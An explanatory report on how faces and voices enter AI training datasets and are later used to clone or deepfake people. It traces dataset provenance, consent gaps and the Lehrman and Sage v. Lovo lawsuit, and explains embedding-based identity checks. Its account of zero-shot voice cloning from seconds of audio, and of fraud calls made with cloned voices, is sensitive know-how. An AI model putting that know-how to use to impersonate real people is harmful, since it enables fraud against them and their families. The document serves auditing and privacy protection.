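# Face and voice data in AI training sets, and how it leads to impersonation

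## Background: how a recording becomes an impersonation

Voice cloning is the use of software to produce new speech in the voice of a particular person. Face deepfakes do the same for appearance: a model generates a photo or video of someone doing something that never happened. The models behind both learn from recordings of real people. Some of those people signed a contract or volunteered. Many others posted a video, spoke on a podcast or appeared in somebody else's photo, and software later collected the file along with a great many more. Such recordings carry biometric data, meaning measurements of a face, voice or body that can identify a person. (Laws use the term more narrowly, and they differ on what it covers.)

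The technology has good uses. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), the term "voice cloning" probably comes from a research group, including King, that made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to speak. The same technology lets people phone a family in a relative's voice or put a classmate's face on a pornographic image.

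### The chain

A recording becomes an impersonation in four links:

1. Someone publishes a recording or hands it over.
2. The recording enters a training corpus, the collection from which a model learns.
3. A model learns from the corpus.
4. Someone uses the model to imitate a person.

The first link usually involves several people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the data subject, whose face or details the file contains, from the owner of the file, the uploader who puts it online and the host who runs the website. A wedding photographer may own a picture, the photographer's company may upload it, and a guest who appears in it may never learn that it is online. People who hand over a recording themselves, such as a voice actor who records for a fee or a volunteer who reads sentences for a research project, have at least made some agreement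 that someone can check later.

The second link mostly happens by scraping, which means collecting material from websites automatically and in bulk. Hong and colleagues examined an image dataset called CommonPool. Its makers extracted image URLs and their captions from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. They downloaded and filtered the images but released only the table of URLs and captions. Anyone who wants the pictures has to run a script that fetches each one from the website that hosts it, so the scraping happens again with every download. Taking a photo offline therefore keeps it out of later downloads but doesn't remove the copies people have already made. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that each person who downloads such a dataset is responsible for following the terms of the sites it points to.

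Speech datasets are built in a similar way. King describes a typical procedure in which software scrapes audio from YouTube videos, audiobooks and other sources, finds the parts that contain speech, separates the speakers, transcribes the words and discards poor recordings. Separating speakers is much easier than identifying them. King notes that nobody has properly analysed which people the public speech datasets contain.

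The third link is training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output resembles the corpus. The finished model consists of these weights rather than the recordings, although Hong and colleagues cite research in which image generators produced near copies of some of their training pictures.

At the fourth link, a user gives the finished model images or recordings of one person and tells it what that person should say or do. For a voice, the user can type the words (text-to-speech) or speak them and have the model change the voice (voice conversion). For a face, the user can write a description or supply a video.

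### Two places where biometric data enters

Biometric data enters this chain at the second link and again at the fourth, and the two entries do different work.

The training corpus contains the faces or voices of many people. Each person has little effect on the result, but the model learns from all of them together how faces or voices vary, such as what an older voice sounds like or how a face changes as it turns. The reference sample is the short clip or photo of the person to be imitated, which the user supplies at the fourth link. Imitating someone from a reference sample alone, with no further training, is called zero-shot cloning. King calls it the most popular task in current text-to-speech research, and researchers often attempt it with about three seconds of speech.

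Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* that a zero-shot voice model can copy speakers whose recordings were not in its training data, so removing the influence of one person's recordings does not stop the model from copying that person.

The corpus still limits which voices a model can clone. King listened to demonstration clips from VALL-E, a Microsoft model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, and found that it could not reproduce Scottish accents. King thinks the model can probably produce only voices like those it learned from. This is one expert's judgement of one model's clips, and a model with a broader corpus might well manage the accent. But it fits Kim and colleagues' account, in which a model can copy a stranger's voice if its corpus included enough people who sound somewhat like that stranger.

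In fine-tuning, the user trains a finished model further on a small set of data, such as twenty photos of one person. This set contains only the target's data, as a reference sample does, but it also changes the model, as a corpus does. Anyone who gets a copy of the altered model can then imitate that person without the photos.

Three invented people show what difference this makes.

Halima hosts a podcast. A scraper collected her episodes, and they are in a speech model's training data. Two years later her voice is used again, when a fraudster cuts a few seconds from a recent episode, feeds the clip to that model as a reference sample and phones her bank.

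Dennis is retired and has never put anything online, and no training corpus contains recordings of him. His daughter posts a birthday video in which he gives a short speech. Someone clones his voice from the video and uses it to call his sister and ask for money. His voice was used only at the fourth link, as the sample to clone, and the model could copy it because it had been trained on recordings of other people.

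**Ruth** is the wedding guest in the third row. The photographer's picture is in an image corpus used to train a commercial image generator. Her face entered the chain once, at the second link, and nobody has ever made a fake of her.

Nobody can tell Halima's case from Dennis's by listening to the calls. A convincing clone is weak evidence that the target was in the corpus, because zero-shot models can produce one whether or not it was. King criticises researchers for showing off a model's "celebrity" voices without checking whether the celebrity's speech was in the training data, and thinks it highly likely that it was.

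Ruth's case raises the question of whether there is any harm when no imitation follows. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), which sorts the harms in reported incidents with synthetic speech, would count her case as a harm. It uses "identity theft" for copying a specific person's likeness to commit a crime, which is what happened to Halima and Dennis. It uses "identity hijack" for taking someone's likeness for commercial gain without caring who the person is, and says this typically happens when companies train speech generators on people's voices. The paper is about speech, but the distinction applies easily enough to faces.

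### How software decides that two recordings show the same person

Checking a corpus and judging a clone both depend largely on telling whether two recordings are of the same person. Software does this with an encoder, a model that turns a face or voice into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the encoder so that it gives similar embeddings to recordings of one person and different embeddings to recordings of different people. *FaceNet* (Schroff, 2015) described an early system of this kind for faces, in which the distance between two embeddings measures how alike the faces are.

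An encoder needs its own training corpus. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) trained the speaker encoder in *ReDimNet2+* partly on YouTube speech, so a tool for finding people in scraped data may itself have been trained on such data.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Then divide by the length of each list, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

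similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher number means a closer match. Real embeddings run to a hundred numbers or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives these embeddings for three voice recordings:

- A, a clip that is certainly Halima: (2, 1, 2)
- B, an unlabelled clip: (1, 2, 2)
- C, another unlabelled clip: (2, −2, 1)

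Each list, treated as a vector, has length 3 because its squared entries add up to 9. For A and B, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For A and C, the products add up to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44.

To decide from a score whether two samples come from the same person, the checker has to choose a threshold and treat every pair at or above it as a match. With a threshold of 0.7, the checker concludes that B is Halima and C is someone else.

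Either verdict can be wrong. If B is Halima's sister, the checker has made a false match. If C is Halima with a heavy cold on a bad phone line, it has made a false non-match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the sister, but also any genuine clip of Halima that scores 0.89. A threshold of 0.4 would accept the clip with the cold, but also any stranger's clip that scores 0.44.

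Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) give the standard definitions of the two error rates in *Contamination at the Operating Point*. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between recordings of the same person that score below it. Testers of face recognition systems usually fix the false match rate in advance and then report the false non-match rate. To get a false match rate of one in a thousand from 10,000 pairs of different people, the tester sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the tenth highest. Speech researchers often prefer the threshold where the two rates are equal, and they call that shared value the "equal error rate". *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting voices against cloning, sets its threshold this way.

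A false match rate that sounds low can be useless for a search. Someone who compares Dennis's voice with a million different speakers, at a false match rate of one in a thousand, should expect about a thousand matches with strangers even if none of the speakers is Dennis. Dai and colleagues similarly note that in a face search, the best score among millions of candidates can be high even when the person is absent.

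A threshold is also specific to one encoder and one way of preparing the input, so "a similarity of 0.7" means little without both. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found that papers on hiding faces from recognition software repeatedly used the same four thresholds, although they prepared their photos in different ways. The thresholds worked roughly as intended on photos cropped and aligned to the face, but on whole photos they allowed more false matches than intended.

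Dai and colleagues conclude that anyone auditing a corpus should use an encoder that was not trained on it. Training pushes apart an encoder's representations of the people in its training corpus, so it scores them differently from people it was not trained on.

Clones make the comparison harder still. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) tested whether similarity scores can show which Japanese voice actor a clone imitates. Clones tended to score lower against their target than the target's real recordings did, so a threshold that suits real speech missed some of them. According to Kato, a threshold that is too high leaves a real victim without a match, while one that is too low leads to someone being accused over a resemblance they had nothing to do with, or gives a voice actor a claim against an innocent party.

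A speaker embedding also measures less of a voice than a relative hears. King explains that speaker encoders respond mainly to physical traits of the vocal tract and generally miss accent and personal speech rhythm. Dennis's sister may recognise him by the way he pauses, which the score will barely reflect.

Some cloning models also use embeddings. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) uses YourTTS, a model that receives an embedding with every training recording and so learns how embeddings relate to voices. YourTTS can then approximate a new speaker's voice from the embedding of one clip. King thinks a single embedding cannot rebuild a voice by itself, but can steer a model that is already able to produce that voice or a similar one. Many newer speech models take the clip directly instead of an embedding, while some image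 generators accept a face embedding.

### Who has to act

Different people control each link, and what they can do differs.

| Link | Who has to act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publication | Publisher (the uploader and the website) | Ask the people in the recording, limit who can see it, tell scrapers to stay out |
| 2. Corpus | Dataset maker, and anyone who downloads the dataset | Trace sources, check consent, leave people out, keep records |
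| 3. Training | Model developer | Choose the corpus, test the model, decide whether to release its weights |
| 4. Imitation | Cloning service | Check that the person in the reference sample agrees, mark the output as synthetic |
| 4. Imitation | Platform that carries the fake | Find it, label it or take it down |
| 4. Imitation | Victim | Keep evidence, report the fake, warn others |

Within this list, Hutiri and colleagues distinguish between creators, who put resources into training a model, and deployers, who use an existing one with little or no extra training. A company that trains a model and sells cloning on its website is both.

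The dataset maker can't protect Dennis by removing recordings, because the corpus has none of his. After his daughter's post, the first party to handle his voice is the cloning service. It can ask the user for a statement of consent, or it can require a live reading that matches the speaker, as the Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026) does for its more elaborate clones. If the fraudster runs a freely available model at home, no service is involved, and the last party who could have added a check is the developer who released the weights.

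Dennis and his sister are both victims in his case. The fraudster took his voice, and she may lose money. She can hang up and call him back, but he may not learn about the clone until she calls. Ruth has no fake to report and probably does not know that the corpus exists, so only the photographer, the dataset maker or the developer can protect her.

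## Find where a corpus got its faces and voices

Tracing a corpus means working back from its files to where each recording first appeared. This can take several steps, because many datasets are copies of older ones or extracts from them. Tracing was simplest when researchers took the photographs themselves.

### Faces: from photo sessions to the web

The Face Recognition Technology (FERET) database contains photos from 15 sessions held between August 1993 and July 1996. NIST, the US standards institute, records who directed the sessions and that the team used the same physical setup each time. The database had 14,126 images of 1,199 people, and researchers had to request a copy. The government spent $6.5 million on it, according to *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021).

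Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets made between 1976 and 2019. They found that papers on posed collections often mention the subjects' consent and who owned the photos. For instance, the organisers of a government test in 2000 reported that their subjects were unpaid volunteers who knew the purpose of the study and had agreed to it.

Posed photos were expensive, and the early software could fail when the lighting changed or someone put on glasses. Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW, appeared in 2007 and used news photos from the web instead. The paper that introduced it, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, reports 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Raji and Fried give 1,680 people, which is the number with at least two photos. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traces LFW's faces to an older dataset, Faces in the Wild, which took them from Yahoo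 News articles.

Face datasets then grew quickly. In Raji and Fried's survey, the average dataset has about 11,000 images in the decade before LFW, 46,000 in the years just after it, and 2.6 million from 2014 on, when deep learning had made very large collections useful. Some faces came from sources other than websites, such as mugshots, visa photos, and footage from cameras in a café or on a university campus.

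Microsoft researchers published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016. Harvey, who runs Exposing.ai, a project that traces face datasets, reports in *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) that it has about 10 million web images of nearly 100,000 people. Peng and colleagues report only 10,000 people, but a cleaned version of the dataset lists 94,682 identities, so Harvey's number must be closer. The word "celebrity" is misleading because the dataset includes journalists. Harvey searched the names and found 798 of them, with 69,219 images.

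Microsoft also published a list of a million names, most of them without pictures, for other researchers to use as search terms. A joint laboratory of the Chinese company SenseTime and a Hong Kong university used the list to add about 7 million images of 285,000 people. A person whose face was not in Microsoft's download may therefore be in a version that another team built from it. Harvey found the dataset cited in work from IBM, Hitachi, Huawei and China's National University of Defense Technology, among others.

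MegaFace's photos came from Flickr, where families and photographers had uploaded them. In 2014 a group that included Yahoo researchers released 99.2 million Flickr photos as a collection called YFCC100M, and in 2015 researchers at the University of Washington made MegaFace from a subset of it. Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021) counts 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 identities, from the albums of 48,383 Flickr users. All the photos had Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms, and 69 percent of those licences prohibited commercial use. The organisations that downloaded MegaFace included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

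MegaFace gives each photo's Flickr address but not the photographer's name. While the photo is online, a checker can follow the address and may find the album's owner. The people in the picture are harder to find, since they may never have had a Flickr account.

### How a web-scale image set comes together

MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace were used to train and test face recognition software. Image generators need a much broader range of pictures, each with a description. The best-documented dataset of this kind is LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. It was built in much the same way as CommonPool. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes each step in enough detail to follow one picture through the process. Suppose that picture is the wedding photo with Ruth in the third row.

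1. **Crawl archive.** Common Crawl's software visits the photographer's website and stores the code of the page. Recent snapshots of the archive each cover about 3 billion pages.
2. **Extraction.** LAION's software searches the stored code for images that have alt text, a short description that web designers attach to a picture for blind visitors and search engines. It now has the address of Ruth's photo and a caption, perhaps "guests at a June wedding". It also guesses the language of the caption.
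3. **Download.** About 300 small rented computers fetch the images. Each one gets through 10,000 addresses in 10 to 15 minutes, so 50 billion images would take the whole group roughly four to six months.
4. **Filtering.** The software throws out captions of fewer than five characters, files under five kilobytes and images that look malicious or redundant. It then uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that computes embeddings for both pictures and text, to measure how well each caption fits its image. An English pair stays in if the cosine similarity is at least 0.28, and a pair in any other language if it is at least 0.26. This step discards about 90 percent of the 50 billion.
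5. **Release.** LAION publishes a table. Each row has an identifier, the image's address, the caption, the width and height, the similarity score, and scores for pornographic content and watermarks.

The table has no column for the people in the picture, the photographer or the licence. The main filter only checks whether the caption matches the image, so a family photo with an accurate caption passes.

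Human Rights Watch (2024) checked less than 0.0001 percent of the table and found 170 photos of Brazilian children. One shows a two-year-old with her newborn sister, and its caption and embedded information give both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. Many of the photos had been seen by few people and did not appear in an ordinary online search, so failing to find a photo with a search engine is poor evidence that it is missing from a corpus.

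Model developers rarely use the whole of such a table. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used several subsets, including the pairs with English captions and 120 million images that software had rated as attractive. Each developer downloads the pictures itself, so two that do so a year apart will get different collections. To know what a model was trained on, a checker needs the name of the subset, the date of the download and, if the developer kept one, the list of downloaded files.

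### How LAION withdrew and reissued its dataset

On 19 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. The researchers searched without viewing any abuse images, mainly by using software that computes a fingerprint of each image and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images, according to the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. A Canadian child protection organisation confirmed matches where it could. The same day, LAION (2023) announced that it was temporarily taking its datasets down. These included LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller set, according to 404 Media.

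LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Child protection organisations and the Stanford researcher had given it lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or an address. Exact copies of a file have the same hash, so LAION could delete matching rows without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links this way and thinks many were already dead. Anyone who wants the new version has to state an affiliation and accept conditions.

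This method works for images that somebody has already found and listed. No comparable list exists of people who never agreed to be in a dataset, and Ruth's photo would pass all of these checks. LAION depended on Human Rights Watch to send it the addresses of the children's photos. In *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), Human Rights Watch describes the result in terms of 720 children, while LAION counts 399 links, all of which it deleted, and says that only some of them led to private information. One photo can show several children, which may explain part of the gap.

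The clean-up also left older copies intact. LAION urged their owners to delete any entries missing from the new table, but could not force them to. The Stanford group had recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that the company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets.

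### Voices: from volunteer readers to scraped podcasts

Speech datasets have also moved from willing volunteers to scraping, though the older kind remains in use. Many of the volunteers read for LibriVox, which publishes free audiobooks of out-of-copyright works. LibriSpeech, a standard research dataset, contains about 1,000 hours of these recordings in English by roughly 2,500 readers. *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of three related datasets as 585 hours for LibriTTS, 60,000 hours for Libri-Light, and 51,000 hours in eight languages for MLS, a multilingual version. All four datasets come from LibriVox, where a checker can look up the book and usually the reader.

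VoxCeleb took its voices from YouTube. *VoxCeleb* (Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, 2017) describes a fully automatic method in which software obtained videos of celebrities, checked that the lip movements matched the sound, and then used face recognition to confirm that the speaker was the celebrity. Although its name suggests only voices, the dataset therefore holds biometric data on faces too, and is relevant to someone checking only for faces. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) describes a sequel that includes red carpet interviews, speeches to large audiences and crude videos from hand-held devices.

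The two VoxCeleb sets are easy to trace because the accompanying data includes the speakers' names and the identifiers of the original videos. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives their total length as 2,000 hours, while *Who Do I Sound Like?* (2018) gives nearly 3,000. The higher figure is right, because the sets contain almost 1.3 million clips averaging about eight seconds each, or some 2,900 hours.

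YODAS is far larger and records less about its speakers. *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) released more than 500,000 hours of YouTube speech in over 100 languages. The third version, from 2026, adds 1.1 million hours. Chen and colleagues searched YouTube for words taken from Wikipedia in each language and kept only videos whose uploaders had chosen a Creative Commons licence. They searched for recent uploads first so that the results would not be only popular videos. People with a few dozen viewers are therefore as likely to be in the dataset as professional broadcasters, and perhaps more likely.

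*Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024) explains that many YouTube-based datasets contain only links with start and end times because YouTube's terms restrict downloading. YODAS v3 contains the audio itself, so deleting a video from YouTube doesn't remove its audio from later downloads of the dataset.

The Emilia corpus holds 101,654 hours of recordings in six languages. *Emilia* (2024) gives its source as "diverse video platforms and podcasts on the Internet" and mentions talk shows, interviews, debates, sports commentary and audiobooks. Halima, the podcaster, could not tell from this description whether her show is in the corpus.

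| Corpus | Source | Hours | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Volunteer audiobooks | About 1,000 | About 2,500 |
| VoxCeleb 1 and 2 | Celebrity videos on YouTube | About 2,900 | More than 7,000 |
| YODAS v3 | YouTube videos with a Creative Commons label | 1.1 million | Unknown |
| Emilia | Video platforms and podcasts | 101,654 | Unknown |

Recent models have clearly drawn on some of these sets. Chen and colleagues say YODAS made possible two model families from 2025: OpusLM, a group of speech language models, and OWLS, which transcribes and translates speech. For their own 2026 paper, they trained neural codecs on part of YODAS v3. A neural codec compresses speech into a compact code and rebuilds the sound from it, and many voice generators depend on one. They compared these codecs with others trained on LibriTTS, so recordings of audiobook readers are still used in current work.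 Emilia was designed specifically for speech generation, and *Emilia* (2025) describes an extended version, Emilia-Large.

There is usually much less information about where commercial voice models got their recordings. Chen and colleagues estimate that all open speech datasets together total roughly 2 million hours, while companies' internal collections can exceed 10 million. Nobody outside a company can trace its internal collection without its help.

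### Why withdrawal does not end use

Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M offline in April 2019, days after a second critical report about it. Peng and colleagues later collected papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it, read about a fifth of them and noted which ones used the data. Among those published in 2020, they found 54 uses: 11 of the original dataset, 17 of a derived dataset and 26 of a model already trained on it. If the papers they didn't read were similar, the total for that year was around 270.

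Peng and colleagues point out that some of the 270 teams may have started their projects before April 2019 or already had papers under review, so they did not necessarily ignore the withdrawal. Total use may also be higher, because the researchers could not find every derived dataset and did not look at use outside published research.

Copies of MS-Celeb-1M were easy to get. By June 2019 someone had put the dataset on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, and Harvey counted 44 downloads there within days. A face recognition competition that October offered entrants a 25-gigabyte file of cropped faces from the dataset. In November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used it.

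Derived datasets spread the images under other names. MS1MV2, one of the most used, at least has a name that resembles that of its source, MS-Celeb-1M. The name Racial Faces in the Wild has no such resemblance, although its makers took its faces from MS-Celeb-1M and sorted them by race with a commercial face analysis service. Peng and colleagues found 41 derivatives of the three datasets they studied, seven of which added new labels to people's faces, such as gender, ethnicity or "attractiveness". A derivative may therefore contain more biometric information about a person than the original.

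DukeMTMC, a collection of video of people on Duke University's campus, is an even clearer case. Its creators withdrew it in the same month as MS-Celeb-1M, but 72 of the 73 uses that Peng and colleagues found in 2020 were of datasets derived from it. The same group, writing for Princeton CITP, called the removal "only a cosmetic response to ethical concerns".

Trained models can remain available after a dataset's images are removed. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the repositories had licences that permit commercial use. Several of the models were face encoders, including versions of FaceNet. A developer who downloads one may never handle the dataset's photos or know its name. Human Rights Watch notes that generators trained on the first LAION-5B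 also retain what they learned from the children's photos that LAION later removed.

### Questions to ask about any corpus

Some makers answer these questions in advance in a datasheet, a standard form that describes a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) uses LFW as its worked example and asks, among other things, what tasks the data should not serve. Where no datasheet exists, or it leaves gaps, the checker has to put the questions to the dataset's makers:

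1. Which named websites, archives or recording sessions did the files come from?
2. Did the makers collect the files themselves or take them from an older dataset? If they took them, put the same questions to the makers of the older one, and keep going until someone did the collecting.
3. When did the collection take place, and when did the developer download this copy?
4. Does the release contain the recordings or only links to them?
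5. How many different people does it contain, and how do the makers know?
6. What did the filters remove, and what did they never look for?
7. What terms came with the original files, and do the copies still carry them?
8. Has anyone withdrawn the dataset or reported a problem with it?

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) recommends looking through data repositories and journalism to see how people have already used a dataset. Archived copies of the dataset's website are also worth checking. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M disappeared with the official page, and Peng and colleagues could find it only in a web archive.

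The clearest sign that a stated source may be incomplete is a description that names only a kind of place, such as "podcasts". Another is a total in hours with no number of speakers, which usually means that nobody has worked out who is in the recordings.

Another warning sign is a dataset named without a reference. Peng and colleagues looked at 60 papers that used face or person datasets, and only six gave an address or other means of access. If a model's documentation gives only a short name for a face dataset, the checker should look for the paper that introduced it and read how its makers got the images.

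Inconsistent numbers are also worth asking about. Raji and Fried found several face datasets whose website and paper gave different numbers of images. Re-LAION-5B has a similar discrepancy. LAION reports removing 65 million pairs for one version and 176 million for the other, which would leave at least 5.6 billion, but it gives the total as 5.53 billion. The cause may be harmless, such as a change in what LAION counted, but until it is known, nobody can say exactly which pairs left the dataset or why.

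Dates can show that a model was trained on a different version of a dataset than the one listed. LAION's Hugging Face page for part of Re-LAION-5B lists models "trained or fine-tuned" on it, but some of those models were last updated in October 2023, ten months before the reissue, so they must have been trained on the original. The page probably lists them because the cleaned set took over the old set's address, and the models' links now lead to it. Anyone who trusts the page would conclude that these models were trained on cleaner data than they were.

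A licence label may also describe the uploader's choice and not the recording's origin. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed text, complains of "rampant license laundering on YouTube". This happens when someone uploads another person's video and marks it as free to reuse. Its makers responded by choosing more than 2,000 channels by hand that publish their own material. Chen and colleagues describe no such check for YODAS v3, so a Creative Commons label there may hide a television programme or somebody else's podcast. (Whether a genuine label amounts to consent from the people in the video is another question.)

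Finally, a checker can look for implausible results. Arabic and Welsh are the two largest languages in YODAS v3, with about 25,000 hours each, while English has about 17,000. Far fewer than a million people speak Welsh. Chen and colleagues took each video's language from a YouTube setting because identifying it from the audio was impractical at that scale. Much of the audio labeled Welsh is therefore probably not Welsh, and a checker who wants to know whose voices are in that part of the dataset will have to listen to some of it.

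## Check what the recorded people agreed to

Even a genuine Creative Commons label only shows that the copyright holder allowed others to reuse the work. The people who speak or appear in it usually hold no copyright, so the uploader can attach the label without asking them. After tracing a recording to its source, a checker therefore still has to find out what the recorded person agreed to, which may be nothing or something much narrower than training a model that imitates people.

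### A licence from somebody else

The Flickr users who uploaded MegaFace's photos chose the Creative Commons licences, and the people in the pictures had no part in the choice. If Ruth's photographer had put the wedding album on Flickr, MegaFace could have included her face without breaking the photographer's terms.

The same gap exists for voices. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *HEAR Who Said What* that dataset and copyright licences "do not themselves constitute consent for voice cloning". To train a speech model to work out who said what in a conversation, they took about 5,200 clips from VoxMM, an existing dataset of real conversations, and used cloning software to re-speak some sentences in another speaker's voice. Without asking the speakers, they produced about 20,000 clips in which real people appear to say things that somebody else said.

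The team restricted who can get the synthetic audio. Researchers have to give their name, institution and purpose, and sign an agreement that bans impersonation, redistribution and commercial use. Anyone whose voice is in the collection can ask for its removal from later releases. These measures probably reduce misuse, but speakers have to request removal themselves, and they would first have to learn that the dataset exists. The team also removed speakers' names to protect their privacy, which makes it harder for speakers to find their own recordings.

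### Account terms

Someone who opens an account with a podcast host or a meeting app usually accepts terms that let the company use recordings to provide and improve its services. The user can't tell whether "improving services" means fixing a fault in noise reduction, training software that transcribes speech or training a model that clones voices.

*PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (Sharma, Zhou and Berisha, 2025), an interview study of 20 professional voice actors, reports that a large technology company used AI to translate a podcaster's speech and clone the voice without a clear opt-in. The podcaster added background audio to obstruct the feature. The paper doesn't name the company, so readers can't check the account against the company's terms.

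Another weakness of account terms is that only the account holder accepts them. Halima may have agreed to her podcast host's terms, but her guests did not. Complaints about such recordings have reached the courts. *Zoom collected Illinois users' voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) describes a suit on behalf of meeting participants, and *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports other suits over user recordings.

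### A recording for one purpose, used for another: Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York who took jobs through Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell services. The federal judge's ruling in their case, *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), gives the fullest account of what happened.

In October 2019, a buyer with the screen name "tomlsg" contacted Sage. The actors say this was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo, which sells synthetic voice-overs. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the buyer replied that they were test scripts for radio ads, which the client would use only internally, and that they would "not require rights of any sort". Sage asked again about broadcast use, got the same answer and delivered the recordings for $400.

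In May 2020 an anonymous buyer, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to record scripts for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the client would not use the scripts for anything else or rearrange them. The buyer agreed to both conditions, and Lehrman received $1,200.

On 11 July 2023 the two actors listened to a podcast episode whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the episode was about the dangers of AI, and that Lehrman also heard the voice in YouTube videos about Russian military equipment. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped produce the podcast, confirmed that the narration was made with a paid Lovo subscription.

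Lovo was selling a clone of Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The actors believe that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice. Lovo also played Sage's real recording next to her clone in a 2020 pitch to investors, then posted the pitch on YouTube.

When the actors' lawyers complained in August 2023, Lovo replied that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings. It called this use "fully permissioned" and said it had removed the voices, which the actors dispute. Lovo thus confirmed whose recordings it had used for each clone, which a checker can seldom establish, so nobody had to infer it from a similarity score.

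Lehrman and Sage sued in May 2024, and on 10 July 2025 Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether it would amount to a legal wrong. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Lovo did what they allege.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages covered the recordings, the price and the limits on use |
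| New York Civil Rights Law, which requires written consent to use a voice commercially | Survived | "Voice" includes a recognisable clone, even one with an invented name |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright: Sage's real recording in promotion | Survived | Lovo had not bought the right to promote itself with it |
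| Copyright: training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could amend it | The complaint never explained what training is |
| Copyright: speech produced by the clones | Dismissed | Copyright protects a recording, but not the voice or new sounds that imitate it |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a sign of who made a product |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and showed no loss of a kind that New York compensates |
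| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law takes the place of such claims |

The messages mattered more than Fiverr's standard terms. Under those terms, someone who buys a voice-over may use it forever and for any purpose, but must pay extra to use it in advertising spots. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami) describes this as a licence for noncommercial use, but the wording that Oetken quotes is broader. Lovo argued that the licence covered training. Oetken found it plausible that the buyers' promises in the chat had overridden it, and accepted that messages sent under screen names can form a written contract. Lovo's argument would have been much stronger if the actors had delivered their files without asking any questions.

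Oetken also noted that Lovo's customers could be liable under the Civil Rights Law. A company that builds on someone else's voice model could therefore be liable if the people recorded did not consent.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the training claim, according to the docket posts on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *lerhman v lovo* page. The court never ruled on that request. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company filed on 27 May 2026 for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the company's assets. That filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company, and Oetken paused the case the next day.

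Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities figure presumably leaves out anything the actors might win. The halt also prevents outsiders from taking control of the company's property. If that property includes the recordings and the clones, Lehrman and Sage may have little say over who buys them.

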